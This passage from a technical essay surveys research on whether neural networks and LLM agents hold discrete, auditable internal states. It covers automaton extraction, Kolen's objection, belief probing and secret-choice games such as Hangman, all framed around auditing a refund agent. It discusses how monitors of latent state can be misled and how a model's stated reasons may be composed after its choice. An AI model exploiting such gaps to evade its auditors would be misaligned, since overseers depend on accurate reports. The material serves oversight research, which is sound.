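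An agent that needs only a good prediction could round its belief to two decimal places, since it would predict nearly as well with those hundred or so values as with a continuous range. The rounding errors would not build up, because the chance that the service has changed pulls different beliefs towards each other. The gap between any two beliefs, measured in log odds, shrinks by at least a fifth with each check.

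Yes-or-no decisions are harder to reproduce with a short list of states. Suppose the agent retries whenever its belief that the service works exceeds 0.5. It would retry at both 0.559 and 0.919, so an auditor might put both in a state called "thinks the service works". But another signal B lowers the first belief to 0.232 and the second to 0.559, so the agent would wait in the first case and retry in the second. The auditor has to split the state, and may then have to split the new states too.

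### What a network can track

A network may be unable to keep track of a task's states even when the task needs only finitely many. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) define a state-tracking problem as one in which the solver reads a series of updates to the world and must say what the world is like afterwards. In their simplest example, each input either flips a light switch or leaves it alone. In a harder one, the solver reads instructions for rearranging five balls, such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5", and must say where ball 5 ends up. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can solve this problem.

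Whether a network can do the same depends on how it carries information forward. A recurrent network keeps a vector and updates it at each input. A transformer has no such vector. It passes the whole text through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can draw on earlier ones. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, look recurrent. They update a state vector *h* from the input *x* by the rule

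*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. S4 uses the same *A* at every step, and Mamba's *A*ᵢ only rescales each component of *h* separately. A recurrent network also applies a nonlinear function at each update, which forces it to work through the steps in order. Without that function, S4 and Mamba can process all the steps in parallel.

Merrill and colleagues prove that this speed comes with a limit on what the networks can compute. With a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba cannot solve the five-ball problem for sequences of every length, while a recurrent network needs only one layer to do so. Earlier work had shown the same limit for transformers. The proof places S4, Mamba and transformers in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may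 get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. The result assumes that the two classes differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

Merrill and colleagues trained networks to combine long sequences of operations drawn from three sets. Each set had 60 operations, so differences in difficulty came from how the operations combine, not from how many there were. Recurrent networks with one layer learned all three tasks at every length tested. For the two sets in which the order of operations matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. One of those two sets lies within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain why the networks needed more layers for it. A version of S4 in which the input fully determines *A* learned every task with one layer and can still run in parallel.

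These proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with input length. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, keep it fixed, as real hardware does, and find a tighter limit. Their transformers can recognise exactly those patterns for which the smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The pay-once monitor qualifies because its count only goes from none to one to more than one. The light switch doesn't qualify, and neither does a record of whether a case is open if customers can keep reopening it.

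Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On all five languages within the predicted limit, the best run scored 100 percent. On the light-switch problem, the best run scored 52.1 percent, little better than guessing, while a recurrent network scored 100 percent. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a network keeps the automaton's states distinct. On one language outside the limit, a transformer chose permitted symbols up to 98.3 percent of the time, even though its activations for different states overlapped.

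Deployed transformers normally receive information about word positions, which the main theorem leaves out, so they are less restricted in that respect. All these results also concern inputs of unlimited length, and a network with many layers may track a dozen swaps perfectly. This makes auditing difficult, because a 120-state machine might match the network on every short run and then fail on a longer one.

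### Writing the state down

A language model can work around the limit set by its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps, because it runs the whole network again for each new token. If the balls start in the order 1 2 3 4 5 and the first swap is between the first and third positions, the model writes "3 2 1 4 5". To swap the third and fifth positions next, it only has to read that line and write "3 2 5 4 1". Each update takes the same small amount of work, however many swaps came before. The proof in the previous section that agents with external memory can compute anything also relies on storing intermediate results outside the network.

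An auditor can also check each written line against the line before it, but this doesn't prove that the network used the text. In a short problem, the network could compute the answer directly from the original instructions and write out steps it didn't use. This is less plausible in a long problem, because beyond some length a network with a fixed number of layers can't find the answer without intermediate results. Written steps are therefore better evidence about long calculations of this kind than about short ones. They don't make the whole agent easy to verify, since unlimited written memory also made safety undecidable in the previous section.

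### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, several research groups trained small recurrent networks to recognise formal languages and then tried to extract a finite automaton from each network. They clustered the network's activation vectors, treated each cluster as a state and recorded which cluster followed which. This can work. Wiles, Blair and Bodén write in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably hold an automaton's states as regions of their activation space, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise.

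In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that the method can produce a finite-state machine even when the network doesn't work like one. His first example is a network with three state units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others gave B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range. An observer who treated the original cluster as one state would see that state behave in two different ways for no apparent reason. Smaller clusters only postpone the problem, because the distances between points grow exponentially and halving a cluster's width delays it by only a fixed number of steps.

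By contrast, each check brings the payment-service beliefs closer together. Rounding is fairly safe when a network's updates pull nearby states together, but can be badly misleading when they push nearby states apart.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes *l* if the dot is on the left and *r* if it is on the right. Each turn gives a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s, and the two lengths differ by at most one. Across many wheels turning at different speeds, these patterns form a context-free language, which a finite-state machine cannot recognize because doing so requires keeping count of the *r*s. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the patterns form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. The wheels are the same, so the extra complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

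The wheel example is weaker evidence against extracted machines than the three-unit network, because the higher complexity appears only when the observer pools many wheels. In the two-region version, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of turn. An auditor usually examines one network, and in that case the spreading cluster is the more serious warning.

Wyss (2025), in *How to Tame Your LLM*, argues that the activations of large language models do collapse into finitely many regions of meaning. The theorem assumes that the operator describing the network's transitions is compact, which means roughly that finitely many patterns capture its effect to any chosen accuracy. The main proof treats deterministic networks, for which this assumption is already close to the conclusion. A deterministic update that preserves the long-run distribution of states also preserves the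 size of every pattern, so the operator can be compact only if that distribution is concentrated on finitely many points. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a finite list of states in a network where nobody has found one.

### Why finite hardware does not settle the matter

An obvious reply to Kolen is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a recurrent network of fixed size has finitely many possible states. The continuum of beliefs is also an idealisation, because a real machine would eventually round two different beliefs to the same value. Li and Cotterell's result extends the point to transformers. A finite automaton can recognise any language that a fixed-precision transformer recognises, even though the transformer's cache grows as it reads.

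The reply is correct, but the list of states is far too long to use. Kolen's network has only three state units. If each holds a 32-bit number, there are up to 2⁹⁶ combinations, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to examine them all. A vector of a thousand 16-bit numbers has about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible values.

An auditor also can't count on a much smaller equivalent machine. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that for some families of fixed-precision transformers, even the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A quantity that grows as 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits when *n* is 10. The paper also proves that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer accepts any input at all, or whether two transformers accept the same inputs. This means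 that any general method for either problem needs exponentially growing memory on the hardest cases. If a transformer accepts exactly the conversations that would trigger an unapproved payment, the first problem is to decide whether such a conversation exists. Particular trained networks may be easier to analyze than the worst case, but finite precision alone doesn't make them so.

The exact list of states would also depend on details of the arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues note that the step-by-step and parallel forms of the same state-space model are equal in exact arithmetic but may differ when a computer rounds. The same weights could therefore give two different finite machines.

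The bit patterns also have no labels, so an auditor who wants to learn whether the network "takes the refund as paid" still has to group them. That again raises Kolen's question of who chose the groups. A grouping is faithful if all the patterns in a group lead to the same relevant outputs and any given input sends them all to the same next group. Finite hardware guarantees that at least one such grouping exists, because each pattern can be put in its own group.

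Kolen allows that the mismatch doesn't matter in one case, when an engineer trains a network only to find a finite-state machine, then discards the network and uses the machine. A checker can then examine the machine that will run, whether or not it describes the network faithfully.

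## Experiments inside networks: looking for discrete states

Despite Kolen's objection, some networks may really work like finite-state machines. Experiments on recurrent networks, which began in the early 1990s, can test this because the researchers usually knew the smallest correct machine for each formal language and could compare it with the one they extracted. A standard benchmark is the seven Tomita languages, which use two symbols and have rules such as "never three 0s in a row". None requires a machine with more than five states.

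### Reading a machine off the vectors

Every extraction method needs a rule for which vectors count as the same state. One early method cuts each unit's range into equal intervals and treats each resulting cell as a state. It worked on networks with eight units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried it in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* on networks with 50 or more units, where even two intervals per unit give at least 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds, the method had often produced over 60,000 states without completing a machine.

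Clustering needs far fewer groups. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a typical version:

1. Run the trained network on many strings. After each symbol, save the state vector and note whether the string so far belongs to the language.
2. Sort the vectors into *k* clusters of nearby vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis use 20.
3. Find the cluster that holds the vector for the start-of-string marker. This is the starting state.
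4. Mark a cluster as accepting if most of the strings that lead to it belong to the language.
5. For each cluster and each symbol, see where the network goes next from the vectors in that cluster, and draw an arrow to the most common destination.

The vote in the last step can hide the problem that worried Kolen. If 60 percent of a cluster's vectors move to one cluster and 40 percent to another, the finished machine has an arrow only to the first. In tests by Merrill and Tsilivis, clustering recovered the correct machine for six Tomita languages, but its accuracy on the seventh was 57 percent, roughly chance. Their own method starts with a separate state for every string in a small sample. It merges two states only if the network classifies both the same way and their vectors point in almost the same direction. It also recovered the first six machines and averaged 99.6 percent accuracy on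 the seventh.

Weiss and colleagues instead use the network as a teacher. They build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, in which a learner works out an unknown finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's proposed machine is right and, if it isn't, requests a string on which it fails. To answer a membership query, one simply runs the string through the network. Nobody can run every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query:

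1. The learner asks membership queries until it can propose a machine that fits all the answers.
2. A separate program sorts the network's vectors into groups, at first very coarsely.
3. The program explores the proposed machine and the network side by side. If they disagree about a string, the learner receives that string and revises its machine.
4. If one group of vectors matches two different states of the proposed machine, either the machine or the grouping is wrong. The program finds a continuation that separates the two states, adds it to the strings that led there, and runs the results through the network. The verdicts either give the learner a new counterexample or show that the group is too coarse, in which case the program splits it.
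5. The process stops when the machine and the grouping agree, or when time runs out.

This applies the Myhill–Nerode criterion in practice. The final machine keeps two states apart only if the network treats some continuation differently from each, so the machine's complexity can't come from how someone divided up the vectors. The machine may still be wrong about strings that the program never tried.

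With a 30-second limit, the method extracted machines from networks trained on random ten-state machines, and the extracted machines agreed with the networks on about 99.9 percent of strings 1,000 symbols long. A failed extraction is more interesting for an auditor. A network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the queries revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method never produced a usable machine for this network, and the last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than guessing. The counterexample is still valid, because anyone can run "25.net" through the network and see that it is accepted.

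### Putting a discrete memory into the network

An extracted machine only describes the network. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) changed the network itself to make its memory discrete. Their networks are a little closer to agents because they play Atari video games, choosing an action at each step and then receiving its result.

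Koul and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network. They then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each memory vector and reconstructs it, and forced every unit in the compressed layer to take the value −1, 0 or +1. They inserted this autoencoder into the path that carries memory from one step to the next, and put a similar one on the features that the network extracts from the screen. Where the score dropped, they trained the combined network further to imitate the original. Finally, they ran the combined network, listed the memory codes that appeared and the transitions between them, and merged equivalent states.

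For Pong, this reduced about 380 codes to three states, one for each action, with no loss of score. Such a small machine is easy to inspect. Each observation leads to the same state whatever came before, so the network plays Pong without using its memory. The Bowling network ignores the screen and plays a fixed series of moves that ends in a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is hard to tell from watching it play. A similar finding about the refund agent, such as that its decision to pay didn't depend on the supervisor's answer, would be very useful to the shop.

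The codes are the memory the running network uses, which largely answers Kolen's objection. But the transition table covers only what happened during recorded play. A memory of 64 three-valued units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible codes, and an unusual screen could lead to one that isn't in the table.

### How states merge during training

Some networks form discrete states without a bottleneck. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added random noise to each unit's input during training. The units passed their input through a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Noise changes the output a lot on the steep part and hardly at all on the flat parts, so training pushed the active units towards outputs of −1 or +1.

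In a network trained on the third Tomita language, the vectors fell into eight tight clusters. For any given symbol, all the vectors in a cluster moved to the same next cluster, so no vote was needed. Merging equivalent clusters gave the correct five-state machine. The networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but remained fully accurate on strings of a million. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández pushed vectors out of their clusters, the vectors returned within a few steps. Because nearby vectors come together here, rather than spreading apart as they did in Kolen's three-unit network, there is good reason to trust this machine more than most.

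Longer training can have a similar effect. Merrill and Tsilivis compared networks after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. Both scored 100 percent on the development strings, but the researchers could extract the correct machine from the later network with far fewer examples. For six of the seven languages, the number of states they extracted before removing duplicates also tended to fall as training went on. So an auditor can't tell from a perfect score whether a network's states have merged.

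van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched the merging happen. They used the light-switch problem from the previous section, in which the network must say whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every string of up to ten symbols, and after each pass through the data they extracted a machine.

At first the machine had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until only finitely many remained. At that point the error dropped on strings of every length at once, including strings of 10,000 symbols.

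Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity, meaning that the network gives similar outputs for nearby vectors. If two strings need the same output and the network is right about only one, training can correct the other by moving its vector towards the first string's vector. Under their analysis, two vectors can merge only if their strings need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, which is the Myhill–Nerode criterion again. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment satisfied it.

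Merging also requires enough data and small enough starting weights. In the experiments, a sharp boundary in these conditions separated networks that solved strings of 100 symbols perfectly from networks that fitted the training data just as well but did no better than chance on the longer strings. Even the successful network kept many redundant states, although its machine was equivalent to the two-state one. Two networks that learned the same rule may therefore yield machines that look quite different until someone removes the duplicate states.

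Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the count on a one-layer transformer learning modular subtraction. Its hidden vectors showed no clear merging. The pattern did appear in its attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, but it is unclear how merging there would produce a finite machine.

### Beliefs and written states in transformers

Merging its states may make a transformer worse at predicting a partly hidden process, since the best predictions can depend on a continuum of beliefs. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from a process with three hidden states. An observer's belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. The researchers recorded the transformer's activation vectors, each a list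 of 64 numbers, and fitted a linear map from the vectors to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

A flexible enough map could produce such a picture from anything, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

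A second process gave rise to 36 distinct beliefs, several of which led to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented them differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between its representations, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-symbol predictions. The map worked only with the activations of all layers together, so someone who examined just the last layer would have missed the full structure.

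Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses these beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested this on transformers trained on the joint output of two small random machines that react to each other. They call the machines agents, but neither is a language model. The transformer's beliefs about the two machines lay in separate parts of its activation space. If each machine had three hidden states and one machine had three possible actions, two separate beliefs would need only 10 dimensions, while a joint belief would need 26.

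Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap to the predictions of an ideal observer who held the new belief. Such edits did not work well for some other processes. Where they do work, the network has a latent state that someone can read and change, but the state is a position in a space, so a checker has no list of values to search.

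Results differ when a transformer writes its state down. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the three sets of 60 operations from the experiments of Merrill and colleagues. The network read a list of operations and wrote out the resulting state after each one. To find which parts of the network mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of one part at a time with activations from a different problem. The answer depended mainly on the feed-forward layers near the end of the network, and in the last of these they could assign 90 percent of the neurons to a particular state. Inputs activated almost exactly the same neurons when they led to the same state and almost entirely different ones when they didn't, so by that standard the network contains a finite automaton.

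The automaton stores its state in the text it writes. Zhang and colleagues found that the network still got nearly every next state right when they falsified older written states, but accuracy fell to 1.7 percent when they falsified the most recent one. The network evidently looks up the last written state and the next operation, then writes the result. Reading the steps alone can't show that the network depends on what it has written.

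Zhang and colleagues then trained the network on examples in which the latest written state was wrong, and its accuracy on such examples rose to 89.6 percent. Their probes suggest that the network was recovering the correct state from its own earlier activations. That makes it more reliable but harder to audit, because someone who read the wrong state in the text could no longer predict what the network would write next.

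The automaton also failed on longer inputs. The network had trained on sequences of up to 20 operations. It got 99 percent of sequences right at 20 operations, 24 percent at 24, and none at 30, while a recurrent network made no errors at any of these lengths.

Without written steps, even shorter sequences may not produce clean states. Li and Cotterell combined the outputs of every part of a small transformer into one vector and trained a classifier to predict the automaton's current state from it. The states separated cleanly for two languages within the limit they had proved. The third was the language from the previous section, whose states stayed intermixed even though the transformer's output was nearly perfect. Even a more flexible nonlinear classifier couldn't identify all of its states, so a monitor that relied on such a classifier would sometimes get the state wrong.

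### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Most of these experiments report that states or beliefs are present in the activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests how much we can conclude from such a finding. The data come from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. Each model has four states and six symbols, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same throughout. For example, from the first state, the process stays put with probability 0.7, moves to the second with 0.2 and moves to the third with 0.1.

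The conditions differ in how strongly the symbols indicate the state. The first state emits its most typical symbol 78 percent of the time in the easy condition, 45 percent in the medium condition and 24 percent in the hard condition. In the hard condition, the other three states emit that same symbol 13 to 18 percent of the time. Each condition has five runs, for 15 in total. Each run trains a two-layer transformer until its predictions are almost as good as an ideal observer's, within 0.02 nats per symbol (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

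X then looks for the four states:

1. Cluster the activations from one set of sequences into four groups.
2. Match each group to the true state that it fits best, and fix the result.
3. Label every step of some unused sequences with its group, and count how often each group follows each other group. This gives an estimated table of transition probabilities, *T̂*.
4. Compare *T̂* with the true table *T*.

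The error is the average over the four states of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

error = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ ln(*T*ᵢⱼ / *T̂*ᵢⱼ)

A perfect table has an error of 0, and a table that made all four states equally likely at every step would have an error of about 0.37.

| Source of the state labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
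| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Same labels in shuffled order | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Clusters of the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

The easy result was only slightly better than that of an untrained transformer with the same design and random weights, and the difference could easily be chance. The result looks like a clear success only when compared with the shuffled labels, where it had less than a third of the error.

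The likely reason is that even a random network passes its input along. Its activations depend on the latest symbol, which in the easy condition usually reveals the hidden state. Clustering the activations therefore partly recovers the symbols, and with them the hidden states. An observer can find a real transition table even if the network has learned nothing. With only the shuffled control, X would probably have credited training with a structure that was there from the start. The same mistake is possible when clustering a refund agent's activations produces a "paid" group, if all the group's contexts contain the word "paid".

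The medium condition gives better evidence. There the trained transformer beat the untrained one in all five runs, by about 0.05 on average.

X also checked whether the groups affect the output. One test replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. Replacements from a different group changed the prediction more than replacements from the same group did. The difference was 0.227 nats in the easy condition, 0.072 in the medium and 0.002 in the hard. A second test replaced an activation with the centre of a chosen group and measured the distance between the prediction and the true symbol probabilities for that state. In the medium condition, the right centre reduced the distance from 0.385 to 0.188, while a wrong centre raised it slightly, to 0.394. In the hard condition, the right centre and a wrong one were equally good.

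These tests are somewhat easier to pass than they sound. X's label for the activations suggests that they come from the end of the second and last layer, just before a simple final step produces the prediction. Clustering groups nearby vectors, and nearby vectors at that point tend to give similar predictions whether or not the network has anything like states.

If the groups were states in the full sense, earlier groups would not help predict the next one once the current one was known. This was roughly true in the easy condition, where knowing the current group improved predictions of the next by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous group added another 0.011. In the hard condition, neither helped.

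In the hard condition, the network predicted well without discrete states, but the hidden states had almost stopped mattering, so there was very little for it to find. An ideal observer who knows the whole model names the current state correctly only 38 percent of the time there. Always naming the most common state would be right about 37 percent of the time, based on the transition table. The medium condition is a fairer test because the ideal observer is right 52 percent of the time. In that condition, the extracted table's error was about three-fifths as large as that of the shuffled labels.

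Other checks support the same conclusion. A second transition table gave the same decline from easy to hard. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations into simpler features, did not improve the results. X could also read an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained activations with a linear map, much as Shai and colleagues did, but the untrained transformer's activations worked about as well, and so did the last four symbols of text. Shai and colleagues did see the fit improve over training, so this doesn't overturn their result. But even when someone can read a belief from a network's activations, the network may not have learned to form it.

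### What it costs to force discreteness

X had to search for discrete states because the transformer's design did not require any. Another approach is to require them during training. In vector quantisation, a network replaces each activation vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, before passing it on. Tamkin and colleagues train networks with a sparse version of this method, which they call codebook features. According to X, they could control a network through its codes on a finite-state-machine task. Because the codes are part of the running network, an auditor could log them without any clustering afterwards.

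A codebook makes the list of possible states finite, but the list can still be long. If a layer used one of 1,000 codes in each of ten places, it would have 10³⁰ possible combinations.

Discreteness can also make a network perform worse. Koul and colleagues found little or no loss in four of their six Atari games. In Breakout, however, inserting the bottlenecks cut the network's score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and further training raised it only to between 377 and 423. In Space Invaders, the score fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430 even after further training. They also tried to train discrete networks for these games from scratch and never got one to play well.

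They traced the losses to rare situations that the bottleneck reproduced badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The discrete network didn't press it and ran out of time. A lost payment confirmation is a similar event for the refund agent, because it is uncommon in the training data and happens when the state matters most. An average score could easily hide such failures.

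### The distance from these networks to an agent

All these networks are tiny compared with language models, and in most of the experiments the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than a network's activation vectors have, so the network would have to compress them. Nobody could compute the ideal beliefs to compare with the network's, either.

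Query methods become impractical sooner. L* tries every symbol from every state with every continuation it has collected. With 30 states, ten continuations and 50,000 tokens, that takes 15 million queries. L* also assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, which isn't true of an agent that samples its tokens at random.

The clustering in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* used the correct number of states and true labels for matching groups to states, neither of which an auditor would have. The paper states that its results support no claim about state machines in large language models. Such a claim would need a candidate state defined independently of the activations, examples held back until the end, and controls for what the visible text already reveals.

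For the refund agent, the candidate state could be whether it treats the refund as paid. A tester could stage several hundred timeouts, varying whether the money went out and what hints appear in the context. The activations would have to predict the agent's next action better than a search of the context for words such as "paid" or "failed". If they did, and editing them changed that action, a monitor would have one useful field to watch. Proving that the agent never pays twice would also require identifying every other part of the latent state that could influence a payment, or adding a guard that blocks a second payment regardless of the latent state.

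## Experiments on state that is never written as text

A refund agent might tell a supervisor that it has settled on an amount and will name it once she approves. If no amount appears in the context, the agent may already have one in its activations or may produce one only when asked, and its message would read the same in both cases. For the small networks in the previous section, researchers could compare activations with a known machine. No such machine is available for a full-size language model, so most experiments test whether the model's later answers are consistent with each other.

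### Claimed choices

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, use a guessing game. They ask a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, supply a reply confirming that it has done so, and then ask whether the number is, say, 4. They put each of the ten questions to the model in 200 separate conversations. If the model holds one number *x*, chosen independently of the question, and answers honestly, it says yes exactly when the question names *x*. The ten probabilities of a yes must then sum to 1:

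Σᵢ P(yes to *i*) = Σᵢ P(*x* = *i*) = 1

Eleven of the 17 models scored within 0.05 of zero because they answered "no" for nearly every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess from 1 to 10 is probably wrong.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model has stored a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, mostly because it said yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of conversations, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent. A model that stored nothing and answered independently for each of the ten numbers at the same rates would get the same total. A stored choice would also give a total of 1 for any range of numbers, but GPT-4o's total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, an average of about 73 percent yes answers per number, and 0.08 with twenty.

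In a longer game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. The game ends in a contradiction once no object on a list of 60 fits all the answers. GPT-4o reached a contradiction after 74.55 questions on average, and avoided one in 13.5 percent of 200 games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control supports this only weakly. When they named the object at every step, the model still avoided contradiction in only 21 percent of games, and the average fell to 68.33 questions. Adding the correct rankings of the objects raised the share of games without a contradiction to 27.5 percent. The game therefore measures, in large part, the model's difficulty with comparisons.

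In the last test, which resembles a mind-reading trick, the model is told to think of four numbers and then to repeat, move and remove them. If it carries out every step correctly, the last number left equals one that it set aside earlier. Among models that answered without written reasoning, the best succeeded in 26 percent of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, succeeded in all of them. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 chose four numbers when it was told to, because by the final question it has all the instructions and can invent the numbers then and work through the steps in writing.

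These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a few slightly newer ones, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their game, the model secretly picks one of ten options and answers yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model which option it picked. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns when the options were numbers and on 23 percent when they were named things. Luo and colleagues treat each answer as a reading of the model's internal belief and conclude that the belief drifts.

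Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may have made no earlier choice to drift from. Shkolnikov told two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contains the same text, and a model with fixed weights computes the same state from the same text, so that state cannot show whether a run will later answer 3 or 7. The difference arises when the model samples its answer at random. Each new question also adds text, which changes the state and shifts the probabilities, so the answers can appear to drift even without random sampling.

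Both models kept a choice reliably once it was in the text. When the context included a statement that the secret choice was option 8, they gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. In a separate test, where they had to give the value behind the option number, both recovered it in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also let the models draw a choice at random and then added it to the history. Later answers followed that choice about 99 percent of the time, as did later explanations. An auditor who asks the refund agent why it settled on $40 may therefore get a reason that the model composed after making the choice.

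Shkolnikov's argument rules out a secret choice that differs between runs with identical text, but it still allows an unwritten preference that is the same in every run. For example, a model might favour option 7 whenever it reads this prompt, and an auditor could discover that by rerunning the model on the saved text.

### A secret word

The game of Hangman needs exactly that kind of choice if the word is to vary from game to game. The host picks a word, shows one blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a theorem about a host whose reply *y* depends only on the visible conversation *H* and the player's new message *x*:

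*y* ~ π(· | *H*, *x*)

According to the theorem, this host can't guarantee both that more than one word remains possible until the end of the conversation and that every reply fits one fixed word. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses U. The host must say that there is no U if the word is "planet", but must put a U in the second position if it is "puzzle". *H* and *x* are the same in both cases, so the host draws its reply from the same probabilities, which can't make one reply certain in the first case and a different reply certain in the second.

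The theorem as worded doesn't account for a host that always picks "planet". Such a host could play without a mistake from the visible conversation alone, because its weights would supply the same word every turn. The player still couldn't deduce the word early on. The proof rules out only a host whose word can differ between games with identical transcripts, which matches Shkolnikov's argument. The experiment suggests that real models don't settle on one word by themselves.

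Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four turns against the model, then continued several copies of the conversation separately. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates, which included the revealed word and were all meant to fit the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the other four and hadn't given the word away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

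| What the model receives at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The conversation and the best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note that it rewrites when it chooses to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| A private note that it rewrites at a fixed step every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

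The existing memory systems failed because they store what people say in the conversation. In one game, Mem0 had correctly saved the user's guesses and the number of lives, but it had not saved a secret word. So every entry in a memory can be accurate while the memory still lacks the fact that the next reply depends on.

The last two rows differ only in what controls the update. With Qwen3 32B, making the update a fixed step in the harness raised the score from 12 to 92 percent. The smallest model's score fell from 76 to 30 percent when it had to patch the note at that step instead of rewriting it. The note was usually under 100 tokens long, roughly a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

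A second task was harder for some models. The model played a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asked about symptoms, and it failed if it revealed the illness. With the note rewritten at a fixed step, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96 percent of the time, but Qwen3 32B passed only 18 percent. Keeping all its reasoning didn't help Qwen3 32B, which had a strong tendency to reveal the illness. A model that stores a fact correctly may still break the rules about using it.

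The private note is explicit state for an auditor, because the harness can log every version of it while hiding it from the player. If the refund agent had to record its chosen amount in such a note before telling the supervisor it had chosen one, the auditor could compare the note with the later payment.

### Whether products keep the reasoning

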